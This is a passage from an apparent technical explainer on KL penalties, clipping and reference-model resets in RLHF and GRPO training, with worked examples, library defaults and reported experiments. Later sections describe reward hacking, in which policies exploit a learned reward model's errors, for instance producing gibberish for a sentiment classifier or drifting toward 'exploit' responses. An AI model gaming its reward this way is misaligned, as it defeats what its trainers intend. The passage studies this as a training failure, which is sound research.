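Both k1 and k3 average to the true 0.193 nats, but k3 is much less noisy. Some code reduces the noise of k1 by replacing negative values with zero. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation* describes this practice in AlpacaFarm, an open-source RLHF framework, and notes that it biases the estimate. In this example, it would raise the average to 0.376 nats, almost twice the true divergence.

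Noise matters more for the step limit, because one update moves the policy only slightly. When the probability of "yes" goes from 0.5 to 0.55, the divergence is 0.005 nats, but the standard deviation of k1 is about 0.1, so measuring the divergence to within 10% would take about 40,000 samples. With k3, a single sample of either answer gives a value within 7% of the true divergence. In the three-token response, the k1 estimate of the divergence between the old policy and the new one is −0.10 nats per token, although a true KL divergence can't be negative. The k3 estimate is 0.020.

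PPO's clipping doesn't need a KL estimate, so training code uses these estimators for the limit on each policy update only to monitor training or to set the coefficient in the penalty version of PPO. For the KL penalty to the reference model, *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) reports that early RLHF work put k1 in the reward and that GRPO introduced k3 in the loss.

### GRPO's penalty in the loss

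GRPO's objective for each token is

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · k3, with u = π_ref(a|s)/π(a|s)

The program averages this over the tokens of each response and over the group of responses to a prompt. The KL penalty to the reference model changes at every optimiser step because π is the current policy, not π_t.

The derivative of k3 with respect to log π(a|s) is 1 − u. Multiplying this by β gives how strongly the KL penalty acts on each token in the three-token response. A positive value lowers the token's probability.

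| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | 0.018 | 0.063 | 0 |
| After one epoch | 0.026 | 0.073 | −0.011 |

Clipping has zeroed the second token's reward gradient, so in PPO the token no longer contributes any gradient of its own. In GRPO the KL penalty still pushes its probability down, slightly more strongly than before. The third token started with the same probability as under the reference model and has since fallen below it, so the KL penalty now pushes it back up.

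The two forms of the penalty differ in their limits as well as their timing. The pull on a token from the penalty in the loss can never exceed β, however much more likely the policy makes that token, because u is positive and 1 − u is therefore less than 1. PPO's penalty on a token, β · log(π_t/π_ref), has no upper limit.

### When the two forms have the same gradient

The divergence KL(π‖π_ref) depends on the policy in two ways. Changing the policy changes how often each response appears, and it also changes the penalty on each response. The gradient has a part for each:

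∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[k · ∇log π] + E_π[∇k]

where k is any estimator whose average is the KL divergence. Placing the penalty in the reward keeps the first part, in which k is just a stored number that multiplies the policy gradient. Placing it in the loss keeps only E_π[∇k], because automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients, can't trace the effect of the parameters on which tokens the policy drew.

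The gradient ∇k1 equals ∇log π, which averages to zero because the probabilities sum to 1. Putting k1 in the reward therefore gives the correct KL gradient on average, but putting it in the loss does nothing to hold the policy near the reference. In Tang and Munos (2025), *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, a toy policy over 100 options trained only on the k1 loss drifted further from its reference, probably because the updates were pure noise.

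That average is zero only while the samples come from the current policy. After the first optimiser step, π differs from π_t, which generated the samples, and a loss that contains log π lowers the probability of what π_t wrote. On average, this increases KL(π_t‖π). A program that puts k1 in the loss and takes several steps per batch therefore loses the pull toward the reference model and also works against the step limit.

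For k3, E_π[∇k] is the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), taken at each position, so GRPO's penalty still pulls the policy towards the reference model. Tang and Munos call this pull an accident because it comes entirely from the u − 1 term that Schulman added to reduce noise. Placing k3 in the reward is worse because it gives the correct gradient minus the gradient of the reversed divergence, so part of the update pushes the policy away from the reference.

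| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | correct gradient | zero on average |
| k2 | wrong gradient | correct gradient for each token taken alone |
| k3 | correct gradient minus that of KL(π_ref‖π) | gradient of KL(π_ref‖π) for each token |

Although k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence, it has the right gradient when used in the loss. Its derivative is log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π, the same as k1 in the reward gives for a single token. So for a model that makes one choice per prompt, k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss give the same gradient for each sample at the first step on each batch.

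For whole responses, the two forms agree on average only if a token has no effect on how much the policy diverges later. The loss form penalises the first token of the example by 0.02, for its own divergence, while the reward form penalises it by 0.12. If the first token tends to lead to text where the policy and the reference disagree, only the reward form discourages it. For this reason, Tang and Munos describe the loss form as a partial gradient. In one of their experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence between them. Estimates that counted later tokens reduced the divergence faster than the best token-by-token version, and the k3 loss made little progress.

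### The missing importance weight

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, trace GRPO's mismatch to an omitted factor. The tokens in the batch come from the old policy, so an average over them estimates a divergence under the current policy only if each term carries the weight ρ = π/π_t. GRPO applies that weight to the advantage but not to the KL penalty. Their correction replaces k3 with ρ · k3, and the derivative shows why it works:

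∇(ρ · k3) = ρ · (k3 + 1 − u) · ∇log π = ρ · log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π

This is the gradient of the penalty in the reward, except that the logarithm uses the current policy. In the terms of the previous section, the corrected loss gives the recomputed update, and PPO's stored penalty gives the frozen update.

The weight ρ matters even at the first step, when it equals 1, because code that omits it or replaces it with the constant 1 loses the gradient term from differentiating ρ. For the second token of the example, the pull with the weight is 0.10 at the first step and about 0.18 after one epoch, compared with 0.063 and 0.073 without it.

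The omission also changes the end point. For a single choice, Tang and Munos give the best policy under the reversed divergence as

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ* − r(y))

where λ* is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1 (unrelated to the λ in GAE). In the yes/no example with β = 0.1, this policy answers "yes" 95% of the time, while the anchored optimum does so more than 99.99% of the time. The reversed divergence protects answers that the reference model gives often, even when they score badly.

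GRPO's reversed divergence protects much less against unfamiliar text than the usual KL penalty does. Suppose one response is almost impossible under the reference model and scores Δ higher than all the others. With the reversed divergence, the best policy gives it a probability of about 1 − β/Δ whenever Δ is larger than β. At β = 0.1, a score advantage of 0.2 gives the response about half of the policy's output, no matter how rare it was under the reference model. With the usual penalty, a rarer response needs a larger advantage. GRPO's weaker protection is a serious problem when the reward is learned. However, this result describes the ideal policy. A training run can move towards such a response only after sampling something close to it, and GRPO applies its penalty token by token.

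### How much the form matters in practice

The choice between the k3 loss and the correct gradient seems to matter little when the policy stays close to the reference model. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with each, and the curves of reward against KL divergence were similar. They attribute this to KL(π‖π_ref) and KL(π_ref‖π) being nearly equal when both are small, and they expect a larger difference in long runs that move far from the reference.

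Shah and colleagues found bigger effects when they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with β between 0.05 and 1. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β. With k1 in the loss, some runs became unstable, although in theory the term's gradient averages to zero. The two common choices, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, both trained stably, but k1 in the reward gave better models.

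| Model | Mathematics tests | College science tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16% | 4% |

This comparison uses the same β for both forms, but the same β may restrain the policy more in one form than in the other. Raising β lowered the scores in both cases, so part of the gap may come from how strongly the KL penalty restrains the policy rather than from the quality of the gradient. A further test favours the gradient explanation: adding k3 to both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient, and that version also beat k3 in the loss alone.

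Zhang's team reports gains of up to 6 percentage points on AIME problems over DAPO, another method for training on mathematics. The team's method also changes the clipping and updates the reference model during training, so the gain doesn't show how much the missing weight hurts performance. All three groups trained with rewards that a program can check. None compared the two forms using a learned reward model, where the difference in protection against unfamiliar text should matter most.

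### Settings in open libraries

The KL penalty and the update limit have separate settings in verl, an open-source library for training language models with reinforcement learning. Its documentation, *Config Explanation*, lists their defaults as of October 2026.

| Setting | What it controls | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `use_kl_in_reward` | anchor penalty in the reward | off |
| `kl_penalty` | estimator for the reward form | `kl` (k1) |
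| `kl_coef` | β for the reward form | 0.005 or 0.001 |
| `use_kl_loss` | anchor penalty in the loss | off |
| `kl_loss_type` | estimator for the loss form | `low_var_kl` (k3) |
| `kl_loss_coef` | β for the loss form | 0.001 |
| `clip_ratio` | step limit | 0.2 |
| `ppo_epochs` | passes over each batch | 1 |

The page gives two values for `kl_coef`, 0.005 in the sample configuration and 0.001 in the description below it, so anyone who relies on the default should check the code.

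Both switches are off by default, so verl doesn't load a reference model. A default run limits each policy update but has no KL penalty to a reference model. Standard RLHF requires turning one of the switches on, and the sample configuration marks `use_kl_loss` as the one to enable for GRPO.

The single epoch also weakens the step limit. A default batch of 1,024 prompts with one response each splits into mini-batches of 256, giving four optimiser steps. Clipping can act only on the last three, and each of those uses responses not used in an earlier step. verl's *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a Chinese-language list of training parameters, lists the same clipping and epoch defaults and a separate setting for the upper clip bound, also 0.2.

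verl accepts some of the faulty combinations described above. Setting `kl_penalty` to `low_var_kl` puts k3 in the reward, which collapsed in the experiments of Shah and colleagues, and setting `kl_loss_type` to `kl` puts k1 in the loss, where its gradient averages to zero. The loss form also accepts `k1+` and `k3+`, which report the values of k1 and k3 but use the gradient of k2. This corrects the direction of the penalty for each token but still leaves out the effect on later tokens.

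Other libraries use different names for the same choices. Shah and colleagues list the settings that put k1 in the reward:

- In OpenRLHF, set `kl_estimator` to `k1` and leave `use_kl_loss` out.
- In SkyRL, set `kl_estimator_type` to `k1` and `use_kl_in_reward` to true.

Prime-RL reportedly seems to have removed its KL loss term. According to the guide *Align configuration with veRL*, Trinity-RFT combines verl's on/off switch and choice of estimator for the KL penalty in the reward into one setting, `kl_penalty_fn`. The value `none` turns the penalty off.

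### Curves to log

The KL penalty and the update limit need separate curves. For the KL penalty, the program can log the average of log π_t − log π_ref over the batch it has just collected. The three-token response contributes 1.2 nats if the program sums over tokens and 0.4 if it averages, so the value can't be interpreted without knowing which it does. This curve starts at zero, when the policy equals the reference model, and usually rises over the run.

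The useful curves for monitoring the step limit are the divergence between π_t and the updated policy, preferably estimated with k3, and the share of tokens whose ratio is outside the clip range. In the example, the divergence is 0.020 nats per token and one token in three is outside the range. Both values return to zero at the start of each new batch if the training program and the text generator compute the same old probabilities. If the share is well above zero before the first optimiser step, the sampling policy μ differs from the policy in training.

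Monitoring the KL divergence from π_t limits the size of updates only if the program acts on the measured value, for example by ending the epochs early when it passes a threshold, although *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, groups KL monitoring with clipping as a means of limiting updates. Logging the KL to the reference model likewise constrains the policy only if a controller uses the logged value to adjust β. verl includes such a controller for the reward form of the penalty, with a target of 0.1 in the sample configuration, but uses a fixed β by default.

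## What happens when the reference model is updated during training

The calculations so far kept the reference model fixed for the whole run. Several well-known training recipes instead use reference resets, replacing π_ref at intervals with a recent copy of the policy. The penalty's formula and its coefficient in the code stay the same, but as resets accumulate, the penalty acts as a step limit rather than holding the policy near its starting point.

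### How resets compound

Suppose that training reaches the anchored optimum before each reset. Starting from the model π_0, the first period of training ends at

π_1 ∝ π_0 · exp(r/β)

The program makes π_1 the new reference. The second period ends at a policy proportional to π_1 · exp(r/β), which is π_0 · exp(2r/β). After k periods,

π_k = π_0 · exp(k r/β) / Z

After k rounds, the policy's tilt is k/β, so optimising with a KL penalty to a fixed π_0 and a coefficient of β/k would give the same policy. So would k idealised steps with a step size of η = 1/β.

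In the yes/no example with β = 0.72, each period multiplies the odds of "yes" by 4.

| Periods | Probability of "yes" | KL from the current reference (nats) | KL from the starting model (nats) | Effective β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.081 | 0.469 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.024 | 0.614 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.006 | 0.668 | 0.18 |

If a program logged only the KL from the current reference, the logged KL would fall while the policy moved toward answering "yes" every time. The falling KL would make the policy look as if it were settling down.

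GRPO's penalty in the loss has a different optimum because it follows the gradient of the reversed divergence, but its effect also compounds when the reference is updated. With β = 0.1 and a fixed reference, the penalty keeps "no" at about 5% of the answers. Resetting the reference to the current policy after each period reduces the share of "no" from 50% to 4.8%, then 0.43%, then 0.04%.

### A reference that follows gradually

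A program can also move the reference a little at a time. With a geometric running average at rate α, each update is

log π_ref ← (1 − α) · log π_ref + α · log π + a constant

If each round ends at the optimum for the current reference, the policy's tilt is always 1/β more than the reference's. Each update closes a fraction α of that gap, so it adds α/β to the reference's tilt. After t updates the policy's tilt is (1 + αt)/β, and the effective coefficient is

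β/(1 + αt)

Setting α = 1 gives full resets. With α = 0.01, the coefficient falls to half of β after 100 updates and to a twentieth after 1,900. A program would normally average the two models' parameters rather than their log-probabilities. Both methods give the same result for a model whose logits are linear in its parameters, and roughly the same result for a deep network while the two models are close.

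Any constant rate α therefore removes the anchor eventually, but a rate that shrinks fast enough preserves part of it. If α changes between updates, the effective coefficient is β divided by one plus the sum of all the rates so far. Rates of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more than 1, so the coefficient stays above β/2. Rates that shrink like 1/t still remove the anchor, because their sum grows without limit.

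When the run also has a step limit, and the reference moves once per round, the tilt settles into steady growth. For the recomputed update, its growth per round, v, satisfies

1/v = 1/η + β/α

When the reference model moves, the KL penalty only adds to the limit on each policy update. With η = 0.01, β = 0.05 and α = 0.01, the step limit contributes 1/η = 100 and the penalty contributes β/α = 5, so the penalty slows the policy by about 5% and never stops it. The tilt stops growing only when α = 0, which fixes the reference and makes β/α infinite.

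### Resets before the policy has settled

Real runs rarely reach the optimum before the reference is reset. To see what happens then, we can apply the frozen update from the earlier section on joint updates to a run of 10,400 rounds with β = 0.05 and η = 0.01, and compare three treatments of the reference.

| Reference | Tilt after 400 rounds | Tilt after 10,400 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 3.6 | 19.9 |
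| Reset every 400 rounds | 3.6 | 94.3 |
| None | 4.0 | 104.0 |

The penalty to a fixed reference model stops the policy near a tilt of 20. When the reference model is reset during training, the penalty returns to zero soon after it begins to take effect, and the policy ends up close to where it would have gone with no penalty. The value of β has little effect in this case, and doubling it to 0.1 lowers the final tilt only from 94.3 to 85.7.

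### What published methods do with their reference

Whether a penalty acts as an anchor depends on which policy the method compares with and how often that policy changes, not on the penalty's name.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the DeepSeek paper that introduced GRPO, describes an iterative version of the algorithm that updates both the reference model and the reward model once per outer iteration. Each iteration begins by copying the policy into the reference model, then trains the policy for a number of steps with β = 0.04. It ends by retraining the reward model on responses from the current policy, mixed with 10% older data, because the old reward model may no longer be good enough to judge the current policy.

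*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) kept the resets for its reasoning models but, on reasoning tasks, replaced the learned reward with rules that checked whether an answer was correct and properly formatted. The first model, R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps and replaced the reference every 400 steps, giving 26 periods. Each batch of 8,192 responses was used for 16 steps, so the sampling policy changed 25 times between resets. If every period had reached its optimum, the effective KL coefficient would have fallen from 0.001 to about 0.00004.

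DeepSeek also reported an unusually wide clipping range for the later R1 model, whose first reinforcement learning stage used ε = 10, giving a range from −9 to 11. A ratio of probabilities can't be negative, so only the upper bound had any effect, and only on tokens that had become more than eleven times as likely. DeepSeek reports that tighter clipping cut off the gradients of many tokens and hurt performance, while looser clipping risked instability.

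The GRPO baseline that *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses for small models trained from scratch is the extreme case, where the reference changes with every batch. It has no separate reference model, so it measures the KL penalty from the policy that generated the batch. The coefficient is 0.04, as in *DeepSeekMath*, but here the penalty limits each policy update, with η = 1/0.04 = 25. It keeps the policy near the one that generated the data while training reuses that data.

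Some algorithms have no visible penalty, and the reference appears inside a squared loss. The method behind the Kimi k1.5 and K2 models from Moonshot AI trains the policy to satisfy

(1/η) · log(π/π_t) = r − b

where b is the average score for the prompt. Huang, Jiang and colleagues point out that the equation is the idealised step rearranged, except for b. The exact step needs a slightly larger constant, and using the average adds a further pull towards π_t. In the yes/no example with η = 1, the exact step takes "yes" from 50% to 73%, and the loss with the average takes it to 71%. A smaller η shrinks the difference.

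Lambert says in his lecture that Kimi's K2 and K3 recipes have no KL penalty and no reference policy, while Huang's team describes K2's method as resetting its reference every round. They agree that K2 has no fixed anchor, but differ on whether to call the π_t in the ratio a reference.

Rebel, another squared-loss method, avoids b by comparing two responses to the same prompt. In the on-policy form that Huang's team analyses, the denominator of the ratio is again π_t, so the method limits each update. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model, uses the starting model as the denominator. Its online version draws fresh pairs from the current policy but still divides by the starting model's probabilities. When both use observed scores and a squared loss, online DPO and Rebel differ only in that denominator. As a result, the target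 of online DPO is the anchored optimum, while Rebel's tilt keeps growing.

| Method | Policy that the restraint is measured from | When it changes | Role over a whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF with PPO | supervised model | never | anchor |
| Online DPO | starting model | never | anchor |
| INPO and Nash-MD | starting model and previous policy | never; every round | anchor and step limit |
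| Iterative GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* | recent copy of the policy | every outer iteration | step limit over many iterations |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | recent copy of the policy | every 400 steps | step limit over many periods |
| Kimi K2, on-policy Rebel | previous policy | every round | step limit |
| GRPO baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* | sampling policy | every batch | step limit |

If DPO's reference moved part of the way towards the policy at each update, the method would fall between the first two rows and the last two, with an effective coefficient of β/(1 + αt).

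### Why practitioners reset

Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) give the fullest account of the practical reasons for resetting the reference model in *Scaling Up RL*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for about 16,000 GPU-hours with a KL coefficient of 0.0001. The tasks covered mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following, all with rewards that a program could check. They reset the reference when scores on held-out problems fell or stopped improving, sometimes alongside a sudden jump in the KL divergence, and cleared the optimiser's stored state at the same time.

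They argue that as the policy moves away from the reference, the KL term takes up a growing share of the loss until the updates shrink. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives the same reason for resetting the reference model in ProRL, a closely related method. It also says that training with a fixed reference and verifiable rewards stalls after a few hundred steps.

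A fixed reference model is supposed to cause this kind of stall. The stall is a problem only if the remaining differences in score are worth pursuing, which they usually are when the reward can be checked.

The KL penalty may have a large effect even with a coefficient of 0.0001 because GRPO's k3 estimator can become very large on single tokens. Otherwise the coefficient seems too small, since canceling a score difference of 1 would take a difference of 10,000 nats. When u, the ratio of a token's reference probability to its policy probability, is very large, k3 is close to u. If the policy has made a token 100,000 times less likely and then samples it, k3 is about 100,000 and the penalty for that token is about 10, far more than a typical advantage. The survey's formula for ProRL's gradient includes the corresponding term, β(u − 1), which has no upper limit. Such tokens are rare, but Liu's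 team sampled responses of up to about 8,000 tokens at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more common. Resetting the reference model sets u back to 1 for every token. This explanation would account for both the sudden jumps and the recovery, though the team did not test it.

The clearest evidence for resetting is a comparison at the end of the first of their eight runs. When they continued that run without a reset, the score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. When they reset and kept the same settings, scores kept improving. The team can't tell how much of the difference came from the new reference model, because the reset also cleared the optimiser's state. Later resets are weaker evidence because they coincided with other changes, such as more responses per prompt. The final model's gains, including 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles, come from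 the whole training recipe.

### Coverage collapse

Huang, Jiang and their co-authors give a theoretical reason to reset the reference model that doesn't depend on the penalty growing too large. They start from the base model's coverage, which is the average over prompts of 1/p, where p is the probability that the model gives a best response. A coverage of 6 on a single prompt means that one response in six is a best one. That is enough for simple sampling to work, since the highest-scoring of 17 responses is a best one 95% of the time.

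One might expect reinforcement learning to do at least as well, since it raises the probability of good responses. But gradient ascent on the logits changes each response's logit in proportion to its current probability, and this favours common responses over better but rarer ones. Suppose the base model gives the best response a probability of 1/6 and a score of 1. A decent response has a probability of 1/2 and a score of 0.9, and the remaining third is spread over 100 responses that score 0. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.2 has this effect:

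| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the best response | 0.1667 | 0.1661 |
| Probability of the decent response | 0.500 | 0.506 |
| Average score | 0.617 | 0.622 |

In this example, the average score rises while the best response becomes less likely, but the loss is mild. It can be much worse. The paper proves that for any accuracy ε up to 1/64, there is a problem with one prompt, scores no higher than 1 and a base coverage of at most 6, on which gradient ascent needs a number of steps that grows exponentially in 1/√ε to come within ε of the best possible average score and stay there. During training, the probability of the best response falls to an exponentially small value, and the gradient that should restore it almost vanishes. The paper calls this coverage collapse.

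The failure occurs even with exact gradients and a separate logit for every response, so neither sampling noise nor shared parameters cause it. An anchor to the base model doesn't prevent it either. For the policy to come within ε of the best score, the anchor's coefficient β must be at most roughly ε, and an anchor this weak only starts to counteract the loss of coverage after the collapse. The theorem does not cover runs with a stronger anchor, whose optimum is by design more than ε from the maximum.

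### Approximate policy mirror descent

The team's remedy, approximate policy mirror descent (APMD), combines a strong penalty with resets. Each round resets the reference to the current policy π_t, then trains the policy until it is close to that round's optimum, π_t · exp(ηr)/Z, where η is one divided by the penalty coefficient.

An exact round multiplies each response's probability by e^{ηr} before normalization, whatever that probability is, so the best response becomes more likely relative to all the others. In the example above, an exact round with η = 0.5 raises its probability from 0.167 to 0.197. A strong penalty keeps each round's optimum close to the reference, where gradient ascent can find it, and resetting the reference lets these small improvements add up.

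With exact rounds, the gap to the best possible average score after t rounds is at most

log(C)/(ηt), where C is the base model's coverage

For a coverage of 6 and η = 1, that gives a score within 1/64 of the best after 115 rounds. The main theorem allows each round's policy to differ from that round's optimum by a small KL divergence. Reaching the same accuracy then takes 160 rounds. The theorem also guarantees that on at least 80% of prompts, every policy along the way gives the best responses at least half the probability that the base model did.

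For PPO with resets and a penalty but no clipping, the authors prove that the total number of gradient steps grows in proportion to C/ε³, up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the size of the rewards. This bound and the exponential one both leave out constants, so the comparison between them is only about how fast the number of steps grows as ε shrinks. If those constants were all 1, the exponential count would be smaller at ε = 1/64 but about 50,000 times larger at ε = 0.001.

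### How closely practice matches the theory

In the example with 160 rounds, each policy must be within about 0.00000002 nats of that round's optimum. This condition is sufficient, so looser training may also work, but the authors note that many recipes take only one to four gradient steps per batch.

Resetting the reference model after every step would bring no benefit, because the penalty has no effect on the first step after a reset. That step is ordinary gradient ascent, and training can collapse in the same way. Resets help only if the penalty has time to act between them. The team took 100 steps between resets in its demonstration. DeepSeek's 400 steps between resets, each on responses from a recent policy, look more like this than a reset every batch does.

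The penalties used in practice are also much weaker than the theory's. For scores between 0 and 1, the theory's coefficient is about 1, while the recipes above used 0.04, 0.001 and 0.0001. A weak penalty puts each round's target far from the reference, which is the problem APMD is meant to avoid.

The mismatch extends to clipping. The analysis of PPO with both restraints sets the clipping range just wide enough to leave each round's optimum unclipped, from e^(−2R/β) to e^(2R/β), where R is the largest absolute reward. With β = R, that range is 0.14 to 7.4. The common upper bound of 1.2 would fit this analysis only if β were about 11 times R. A recipe with tight clipping and a very weak penalty therefore relies on clipping to limit how far the policy moves in a round, whereas in the analysis the penalty sets that limit. The analysis also proves no step count for the clipped objective when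 clipping is active, and instead assumes that the program can find a near-maximum.

The complete guarantees, which cover both the number of samples and the number of steps, hold when the policy's logits and the rewards are linear in the same fixed features, but a language model's features change as it trains. The theory also treats a response as one choice, although Huang's team acknowledges that ratios over whole responses can be large and that tasks with many rounds of interaction have not yet been analysed. APMD is therefore more useful for explaining why resets can work than for choosing particular settings.

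### When the reward is wrong

The theory defines success as a high average reward. If the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences, the "best" responses are the ones that model scores highest, and those scores may be wrong. In that case, preserving coverage of those responses helps the policy find the reward model's errors.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a reference model gives an ordinary answer a probability of 0.699, a good answer 0.3 and an exploit 0.001. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, but their true values are 0, 1 and −1. In each period, the policy reaches its optimum with β = 1, and the program then resets the reference to that policy.

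| Periods | Effective β | Average learned score | Average true value | Share of exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 5.7% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.11 | 0.67 | 15% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.32 | 0.33 | 33% |
| 6 | 0.17 | 1.57 | −0.15 | 57% |

The learned score rises throughout, so it doesn't show when the true value starts to fall. With a fixed reference model and β = 1, the policy would stay at the result in the row for one period. That is too cautious, since the true value peaks at 0.79 after three periods, but it prevents the severe drop in true value in the last rows, however long training continues. With resets, avoiding that drop depends on someone stopping the run in time.

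In the second reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1*'s training, DeepSeek-AI added rewards from learned preference models only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. Resetting the reference model put no lasting limit on drift, so the number of steps had to limit it.

The iterative algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* has a better reason to move its reference, even with a learned reward, because it retrains the reward model each time on the policy's current output. By the third period of the example, one response in 18 is an exploit, so new judgements would almost certainly cover some exploits and could correct their scores. That matches the earlier finding by Ziegler's team that fresh comparisons on the policy's own output improved summaries. It works only if the people or programs providing the judgements can recognise the exploit. If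 they share the reward model's mistake, resetting the reference makes that mistake permanent.

Resets also weaken the protection of variety in the responses. In the earlier example of noisy scores, with η = 0.5, a fixed anchor at β = 1 held the log odds between two responses to a standard deviation of 0.58. If the program resets the reference every round, nothing pulls the odds back, so the errors accumulate. After 100 rounds the standard deviation is 5, and noise alone may make one of two equally good responses about 150 times as likely as the other.

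Direct comparisons of fixed and moving references are scarce and small. *ADPO* (Wang, 2025) tested both in a method that trains on noisy preference labels. Moving references did 5% to 11% better in three of four noisy settings. In tests of copying a teacher policy for simulated robots, a fixed reference gave the best result on one robot and a moving one did better on the other. The label noise in these tests was random, so the results don't show what happens when a reward is wrong in a consistent direction that training can exploit.

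Resets are a reasonable choice when the reward is checkable and the run aims for the highest score. Lambert notes that checkable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. If the reward is learned and stays fixed, the reference should stay fixed too. One objective can also combine a strong penalty to the previous policy with a weaker one to the starting model, as in INPO. In the exploit example, a fixed coefficient of 1/3 would stop the policy near the peak of its true value. Huang's team has not analysed the combined objective, so nobody has shown whether it also avoids coverage collapse.

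## Experiments that remove or weaken one of the two terms

The calculations so far predict that without the anchor penalty, nothing stops the tilt from growing, so a run against a learned reward should eventually exploit the reward model's errors, however small its steps are. They also predict that removing the step limit leaves the target the same but may make training unstable. The evidence for the first prediction is fairly consistent, but results on the second depend heavily on the set-up.

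### No anchor under a learned reward

In the oldest test, from 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction in a positive tone, with a fixed sentiment classifier as the reward and no KL penalty. The policy reached an average score of about +8, which corresponds to a 99.97% chance that the text is positive according to the classifier, but the text was gibberish. For each of three unrelated passages, the policy produced the same string, which included "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Korbak's team later described this failure as distribution collapse.

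These runs used PPO with its default settings, which include clipping, so limiting each policy update did not prevent the collapse. An entropy bonus didn't help much either. With a target of 30 nats over 24 tokens, the bonus made the nonsense more varied but no more readable.

Four years later, *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* found a much milder effect. The study trained LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices that have only 0.2% as many parameters as the full model. The reward model was trained on human preferences. A pool of language models compared the trained models' answers with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions. All runs used clipping, and those with a penalty used β = 0.02.

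| Penalty in the reward | Win rate after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| k1 | 46.7% |
| k1 with negative values set to zero | 47.5% |
| k3 | 49.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 49.8% |
| None | 48.2% |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages each model's KL divergence from an even mixture of the two. The supervised model scored 37.0% before reinforcement learning, so every version gained about ten points or more. The version with no penalty did at least as well as the standard one.

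The policy drifted further without the penalty. By step 180 its true KL divergence from the reference model, computed over the whole vocabulary, was about six times that of the run with k1. Its answers also grew longer, averaging 218 tokens instead of 171 on a test that asked for biographies. The share of correct facts on that test was 38.4% instead of 39.4%. Language-model judges may favour longer answers, so the win rate could understate the harm from removing the penalty.

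In all versions, the win rate rose with the divergence up to about 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token, then fell. The runs without a penalty scored well partly because they stopped at a good point. The study suggests that LoRA itself restrains the policy by leaving most of the network unchanged, but the researchers could not check this because they lacked the hardware to repeat the test with full training.

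Wang and colleagues (2026), whose method for correcting the reward was described earlier, provide newer evidence on a learned reward. Their baselines trained without an anchor, since they logged the KL divergence from the initial model but did not penalise it. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B against a proxy reward model that agreed with a separate gold model on 85.7% of pairs, and averaged each result over five seeds. The gold score peaked at a divergence of 27 nats for PPO and 39 nats for GRPO, then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Both algorithms used clipping, so clipping alone did not prevent over-optimisation here either.

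The comparison did not include a KL penalty to a reference model. The closest method was BSPO, which discourages responses outside the range of the training data. Its gold score peaked at 0.96, below the 1.20 of plain PPO. Restraints of this kind can therefore hurt performance more than they help, at least on a small model.

### Whether the anchor does more than early stopping

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained policies against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

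The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of KL(π‖π_ref), they found that it followed

R(d) = d · (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each set-up. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1, where the gold score is b · d. The position of the peak is very sensitive to b. If a is 1 and b is 0.4, the best policy lies 20 nats from the reference model. If b is 0.3, it lies 106 nats away. In the experiments, a barely changed with the size of the reward model, so the improvement from larger reward models came through b. The size of the policy mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

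Simple noise in the reward can't produce a peak. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, a rise of 1 in the proxy score brings an expected rise in the gold score of

Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, half of each gain is real, and the gold score never falls. For the score to fall, there must be errors of another kind, such as errors that grow as the text becomes less familiar. An anchor should guard against these errors.

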